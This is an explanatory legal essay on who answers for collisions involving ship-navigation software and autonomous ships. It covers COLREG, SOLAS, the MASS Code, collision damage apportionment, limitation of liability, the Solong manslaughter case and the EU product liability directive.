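Under Rule 2 of COLREG, nothing in the regulations excuses a ship or its owner, master or crew for neglecting the regulations or any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require. They must also allow for special circumstances, which may mean departing from the regulations to avoid immediate danger. An officer therefore cannot defend a collision just by showing that the software's recommended turn complied with COLREG. If a competent officer would have seen that the turn was dangerous, following the recommendation was a fault. Rule 2 does not mention software suppliers, and it is unclear whether "crew" includes an operator ashore.

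SOLAS regulation V/34-1 forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company or anyone else from preventing or restricting a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life or protection of the marine environment. The ISM Code also requires the company's safety management system to state that the master has overriding authority and responsibility for such decisions. A company that forbade its masters to reject the software's advice would probably break both rules. Neither rule protects the master from the consequences of a bad decision.

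Paragraph 14.2 of the MASS Code makes the master responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, whatever the software is doing. It also calls for clear lines of authority between the crew and remote operators. Governments had agreed two years earlier that a master can delegate certain tasks but not the overriding responsibility and authority, according to IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024).

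In paragraph 10.5, IMO wants companies that develop, deploy or operate the software to have ways of ensuring accountability, and wants the software to be "auditable and traceable" to them. An investigator should therefore be able to find out which company supplied a program and which one put it into use. The paragraph does not specify what these companies owe anyone if the program fails. *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026), an article by the law firm Hill Dickinson, points out that the Code does not allocate liability at all. A court might still use the Code as evidence of good practice when deciding whether a company was careless.

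### Who pays after a collision

Most maritime countries follow the 1910 Collision Convention, under which each ship pays in proportion to its fault. Suppose that own ship in the crossing example fails to give way, and the other ship fails to act when a collision becomes imminent. Own ship suffers $2 million of damage and the other ship $6 million. If a court puts 60% of the fault on own ship, the calculation is:

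Total damage = 2 + 6 = $8 million

Own ship's share = 0.60 × 8 = $4.8 million

Payment to the other ship = 4.8 − 2 = $2.8 million

The court divides fault between the ships, so it normally makes no difference to the other owner whether an officer or a program made the mistake. The owner of the ship using the software can try to recover money from its supplier, but the purchase contract may limit the claim. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at the purchase price of $100,000, the supplier bears about 2% of the owner's $4.8 million loss.

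Owners are liable for their crews' negligence at work, and the convention holds the ship liable even when a compulsory pilot is at fault. A remote operator employed by a separate company is similar to a pilot, since both direct the ship but are not employed by its owner. Courts may also hold the owner liable for such an operator's negligence, but the convention does not mention remote operators.

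Fault is harder to assign if autonomous software causes a collision even though the owner chose, maintained and supervised it carefully, because it is unclear whether a ship can be at fault when no person was. If a court found no fault, each owner would bear its own loss. The same applies if the cause remains in doubt, so a missing log could help the side that lost it, unless the court treated the log's absence as evidence against that side.

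Owners can also usually limit how much they pay in total. Under the main limitation convention, as amended, the limit for property claims against a ship of 10,000 gross tonnage is a base amount plus 604 units for each ton above 2,000:

1,510,000 + 604 × 8,000 = 6.34 million special drawing rights

A special drawing right is a unit of the International Monetary Fund and is worth somewhat more than a US dollar. The owner loses the right to limit liability only if they personally intended the loss, or personally acted recklessly and knew that such a loss would probably result. PortNews' *IMO Legal Committee agrees unified interpretation on limitation of liability* (2021) reports that governments agreed in July 2021 to interpret this test so that gross negligence is not enough and the master's conduct does not count against the owner.

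The limit on the owner's liability also protects people for whom the owner is responsible, such as the crew. A software supplier probably cannot rely on it, so claimants whose losses exceed the limit have a reason to sue the supplier for the rest.

### Criminal, civil and disciplinary responsibility

One accident can lead to criminal, civil and disciplinary proceedings, with different outcomes. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove that a particular person or company committed an offence, and in England the jury must be sure of it. In a civil case, the claimant usually sues the owner and has to show only that negligence was more likely than not. In disciplinary proceedings, a maritime authority decides whether an officer is fit to keep a certificate, even if nobody was hurt. An officer who accepts a bad recommendation after checking it too quickly may be negligent enough for the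 owner to owe damages, but not for a manslaughter conviction.

It is also uncertain which country can prosecute a remote operator. Article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows only the flag State or the accused person's own country to bring criminal or disciplinary proceedings after a collision on the high seas. The article covers the master and anyone else "in the service of the ship".

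Suppose a Filipino master in a Dutch control centre commands a Liberian ship that sinks a French yacht on the high seas. Read literally, article 97 lets Liberia or the Philippines prosecute but not the Netherlands, where the master and much of the evidence are. Dutch prosecutors might argue that the article does not protect someone ashore in their country. During the 2024 talks, one delegation said that a remote centre, unlike a ship, is not an extension of the flag State's territory, and that the flag State's powers there may need a clear definition.

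### Solong and the conviction of its master

The case of the container ship Solong, which did not involve AI, shows how records and a disabled safeguard can affect a person's guilt. On 10 March 2025 the ship was sailing from Grangemouth to Rotterdam when it hit the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was anchored off the Humber with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. The collision killed Mark Angelo Pernia, an able seaman working at Solong's bow. In February 2026 a London jury convicted the master, Vladimir Motin, of gross negligence manslaughter. *R v Vladimir Motin* (Baker, 2026) gives the judge's reasons for sentencing him to six years in prison. In a separate ruling the same day, the judge set out what had probably happened on the bridge.

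Motin was on watch. The tanker appeared on Solong's radar at about 10:10 ship's time, about 37 minutes before the ships collided at 10:46:57, with Solong running full ahead at 16 knots. According to The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites “Complacency and Arrogance”* (2026), the defence admitted that Motin had made a mistake but denied that it amounted to gross negligence.

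The jury saw footage from the tanker's security cameras and from a thermal camera on another anchored ship, synchronised with sound from both ships' voyage data recorders. These recordings showed the collision in detail but did not settle what Motin had seen beforehand.

Motin said he had noticed the tanker eight nautical miles away, watched it by eye from about three, and planned to turn at one. He said he then failed to switch from autopilot to manual steering and thought the steering was faulty. Baker rejected this account. Motin had not mentioned a steering problem to any of the crew after they abandoned ship, and for a full minute after the impact he did nothing except pull back the engine lever. Baker found it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout from about 10:00 and noticed the tanker only at impact or just before.

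By Motin's own account, he knew about the tanker, which would mean he chose to continue at full speed without trying an emergency stop or warning anyone. Baker considered this worse than failing to notice the tanker, but sentenced him on the basis that he had failed to notice it. According to the ruling, sounding the general alarm would "surely" have saved Pernia.

A decision log could help a court decide whether an officer knew of a danger or failed to notice it. If the officer acknowledged a collision alarm ten minutes before impact and then did nothing, the log entry would be evidence that the officer knew, while an unacknowledged alarm would suggest inattention. Neither would be conclusive, because an officer can silence an alarm without reading it, so the court would also need the bridge audio and evidence of what the officer did next.

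The dispute about the steering is relevant to autonomous ships too. Solong's other captain had put a sticker of a robot's head on the autopilot button and one of a ship's wheel on the manual button because the labels were worn. Motin said he had mistaken the robot for a smiley face and thought it meant manual steering. Baker called this a lie, since Motin had sailed with the stickers for months without difficulty. On a ship where control passes between software, crew and a shore centre, an officer could make a similar claim more plausibly. A log of who held control and what the screen showed would help test it.

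Motin had also routinely sailed with no watch alarm in operation, which Baker described as knowingly flouting SOLAS. Baker made no finding that the alarm would have prevented the collision, and said it would be speculative to suggest so. An officer who is awake but not looking out can keep pressing the reset button. But sailing without the alarm considerably reduced the credit Motin received for his previously good record. Baker started from seven years, the top of the range for medium culpability, and took off one year for mitigation.

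The conviction established Motin's personal guilt, but not how the shipowners and insurers should share the losses. Under the 2021 interpretation, a master's gross negligence does not by itself remove an owner's right to limit liability.

### Seven cases

The table applies these rules to seven ways a recommendation can contribute to harm. It assumes the logs are genuine and complete. "Officer" includes a remote operator who is in control of the ship.

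| Case | Who must explain what | Record that matters most | What the law leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer follows wrong advice | Officer: what checks they made. Supplier: why the program gave the advice | What the screen showed, compared with the radar picture | How far an officer may rely on a program that is usually right |
| Officer overrides right advice | Officer: why another action seemed safer | Bridge audio and the officer's stated reason | Whether rejecting correct advice is itself evidence of negligence |
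| Officer overrides wrong advice, but the replacement manoeuvre causes harm | Officer: the choice and timing of the manoeuvre. Supplier: the original error | Times of the alarm, helm order and turn | Whether the bad advice still counts as a cause |
| Officer does not respond | Officer: whether they noticed. Company: working hours and number of alarms | Alarm log, watch alarm status and bridge audio | How far an overloaded bridge excuses the officer |
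| System gives no warning | Officer: the lookout. Supplier: the missed vessel. Owner: settings and maintenance | Continuous software tracks, compared with the radar picture | How many misses make a program defective |
| Harm occurs during a transfer of command | Both masters: who had accepted command. Company: the procedure | Numbered handover entries from both places | The exact moment at which responsibility passes |
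| Shore centre gives bad advice | Shore operator: the data and wording. Master: why they complied | Radio and radar recordings from ship and shore | How far the shore authority is liable, which varies by country |

If an officer follows wrong advice, whether the officer is held responsible may depend on whether they could have found the error with the bridge equipment. Suppose the software recommends the 10-degree turn that leaves only 0.15 miles between the ships. An officer with several minutes to spare can calculate the new passing distance on the radar and should notice the problem. But if the radar, AIS and software all place the other ship half a mile from its true position, and the ship is out of sight, a careful officer might make the same mistake.

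When an officer overrides correct advice, the master's authority protects the officer only against interference by the company. A court can still find afterwards that the decision was careless. It should judge the decision on what the officer knew at the time, since a safe manoeuvre can look wrong once the other ship has done something unexpected. If courts treated every rejection of correct advice as negligence, officers would have a strong reason to accept all advice, which would increase automation bias.

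The third case is harder because both the program and the officer contribute to the harm. Suppose that the software recommends a turn to port at the 12-minute alarm, and the officer rightly refuses. The officer spends six minutes working out what to do, then orders a 30-degree turn to starboard, which takes another minute to complete. By the earlier formula, the passing distance is:

CPA = 0.1014 × 5 − 0.261 = 0.25 miles

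This is slightly less than the 0.28 miles that would have separated the ships if nobody had acted. The same turn ordered at once would have left 0.85 miles. The supplier can argue that the officer had plenty of time, and the officer can reply that the bad advice caused the delay. English courts have long been lenient with a seafarer who makes a poor choice in an emergency that somebody else created. It is uncertain whether they would treat bad software advice the same way, and six minutes may be too long for the argument to succeed.

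If an officer ignores an alarm, the company may share the fault. It matters whether the officer was hearing two alarms an hour or 61, as on the night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar. The owner normally pays the other ship either way, but the number of alarms could affect the officer's criminal or disciplinary case. It could also show that the company knew of the problem and did not fix it.

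The officer is still responsible for keeping a lookout when the system fails to give a warning. To show that the product was also defective, a claimant has to prove that users were entitled to expect better. This is difficult for camera systems because IMO has set no minimum detection rate for them. A supplier's advertised rate of 98% would not help the claimant much, because a system with that rate would still miss some boats. Dozens of similar misses in other ships' logs would be stronger evidence.

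The MASS Code allows only one responsible master at a time but does not define when responsibility passes during a transfer of command. If the link fails after the new master accepts but before the old one receives confirmation, each may believe that the other is in charge. Companies should therefore specify in their procedures that the first master remains responsible until both have confirmed the change. In the 2024 talks, governments raised the related problem of a master ashore losing contact with a ship that has people on board. One suggestion was that someone on board with a master's qualifications could take over the master's tasks until the connection returned. The adopted Code avoids much of this problem by placing the master on board whenever anyone else is.

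Responsibility for bad advice from a shore centre depends on the centre's role. A traffic service informs or instructs a ship from outside, and the master must still refuse an unsafe instruction. A remote operator who is steering the ship does the work of an officer of the watch. If the same company runs both services, its operators should make clear on the radio which role they are speaking in.

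### What the EU product liability directive changes

An injured person may prefer to claim against the software's maker, and a new EU law makes this easier. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The directive treats software as a product, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that this includes software built into another product.

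According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies only to products placed on the market after that second date. Most systems now on ships will therefore remain under the 1985 directive, which does not explicitly mention software.

The directive will do little for shipowners, because only natural persons can claim under it. A shipping company cannot use it to recover the cost of a damaged hull. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, but excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Both exclusions appear in the Commission's proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, and in the adopted text.

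Suppose that a new warning system on a container ship fails to detect a yacht because of a defect, and the ship runs the yacht down. The results would be:

| Loss | Can the person or company claim from the maker under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The yacht owner's injuries | Yes |
| The yacht, if the owner also uses it privately | Yes |
| The yacht, if the owner uses it only for business | No |
| An injury to one of the container ship's crew | Yes |
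| Damage to the container ship or its commercial cargo | No |

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and presumes the product was defective if the maker refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A supplier that can produce complete logs can better answer such a claim.

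Claimants have three years to bring a claim, starting when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A ship's log kept for only the minimum 30 days may be erased long before a claim arrives. Suppliers, owners and injured people therefore all have an interest in locking the data after any accident.

Makers also remain liable for defects caused by updates they control. They cannot reduce a victim's compensation by showing that a third party, such as the ship's officer, was also at fault. The directive leaves it to national law whether they can recover part of the money from the shipowner. Owners who want to recover their own losses from a supplier still need a good contract.

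### Three views of who should answer

Some people would have the master alone answer for everything that happens on the ship. The best argument for this is that everybody knows who decides in an emergency, when there is no time for a committee. A master who must answer for an accident also has a strong reason to question the software beforehand and refuse to sail with a bad system.

However, the master may not have enough control to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person blamed in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the earlier handover example, the software alerted the operator six minutes before the closest approach, which was too late even for an operator watching only one ship to help. Blaming that operator would not fix the late alert.

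The MASS Code contains a similar tension. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, notes that the Code treats a function as autonomous only if it runs without human intervention, yet also requires human oversight and control. Friedman was analysing an advanced draft, but both provisions are in the adopted text. They are compatible if a person supervises a function that normally runs by itself. The risk is that a company will appoint a supervisor who has the title of master but no realistic chance to intervene.

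Criminal law offers some protection, because a manslaughter conviction requires serious personal fault. But proceedings can harm the accused before any verdict. LISCR (2026), which runs the Liberian ship registry, reports that in April 2026 governments discussed seafarers' continuing problems with arbitrary detention and long legal proceedings. A master whom the law makes responsible at all times is an obvious person to detain, though the problem is not specific to autonomous ships.

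A second view is that software makers, shipping companies and remote centres should share liability according to how much each controlled. The software maker chooses how the program classifies an encounter, the shipping company decides how many ships each operator watches, and the officer gives the helm order. Making each pay for its own mistakes gives them all a reason to prevent accidents. Paragraph 10.5 of the MASS Code fits this approach, since it requires software to be traceable to the companies responsible for it.

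But dividing liability in this way can be slow and expensive. An injured sailor might have to sue four companies in three countries, with each company blaming the others and holding part of the log. Dividing liability could also skew how suppliers design the software. If they are liable for missed warnings but not for needless ones, they will choose more sensitive alarm limits, and crews will get more needless alarms on the bridge. To prevent this, courts would have to count excessive false alarms as a fault too.

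On the third view, the owner pays regardless of fault. The victim has to prove only that the ship caused the harm, and does not need to understand the software. The owner chose the system, profits from the voyage and can buy insurance. Shipping law already works this way for oil pollution, with a few exceptions. A similar convention for hazardous and noxious cargo is not yet in force. LISCR reports that Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified the convention's 2010 protocol together in April 2026, which should bring it into force in November 2027. About 65,000 ships will then need insurance certificates.

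Strict liability may let the supplier escape the cost of its own mistakes, especially if the contract caps its liability. Payment also depends on the insurer. In April 2026 governments discussed a sunken ship whose insurance claims nobody could effectively enforce. Strict liability also does not determine how two ships should share the damage when both caused the collision, so a court still needs to compare what each did.

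The strongest arrangement would use each approach for a different purpose. The owner would compensate injured people and other outsiders first, without disputing who programmed what. The owner could then recover money from the supplier or remote centre according to what each controlled, with no contractual cap for serious safety defects. The master would keep command, but would face punishment only for personal faults that they had the time, information and means to avoid. Owners would pay higher insurance premiums and pass some of the cost on to their customers. The extra cost would be easier to justify for autonomous ships than for crewed ships with an advisory system, where the existing fault rules usually make the owner liable anyway.

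### The Legal Committee's unfinished work

IMO's Legal Committee is responsible for its conventions on liability and compensation. The committee postponed work on liability for autonomous ships in 2024 because the MASS Code was incomplete, according to *Report from the Legal Committee (LEG 111)* by IUMI, an association of marine insurers. Haynes Boone's *New roadmap from IMO for maritime autonomous surface ships* describes an earlier plan for the committee to assess the mandatory Code by 2026. IMO now aims to adopt that Code in 2030.

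The committee revised its plan in March 2025, according to IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025). It revised the plan again at its session of 13 to 17 April 2026. LISCR reports that the committee rejected a proposal at the 2026 session to set up a working group at the next session, calling it premature until the Maritime Safety Committee had made further progress on the voluntary Code. One participant stressed that autonomous ships must not weaken the legal link between a ship and its flag State.

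The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code a month later and invited the Legal Committee to note it. That removed the main reason for waiting, although there is still little experience with the Code. During the same session, IMO noted a view that the roles and responsibilities of the master and the remote centre should be examined carefully during the experience-building phase. Governments could help by reporting who had control in each incident and whether that person had time to act.

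The Legal Committee could start with narrow questions that do not depend on how the technology develops. It could decide whether a remote operator counts as crew, whether a centre run by a separate company can use the shipowner's limit of liability, and whether a software failure without human negligence counts as the ship's fault. For collision damages, the last question would need agreement beyond IMO, because the 1910 convention is not an IMO treaty. Until governments settle these points, owners, suppliers and remote centres can divide the costs among themselves by contract, but those contracts cannot bind the people on the other ship.
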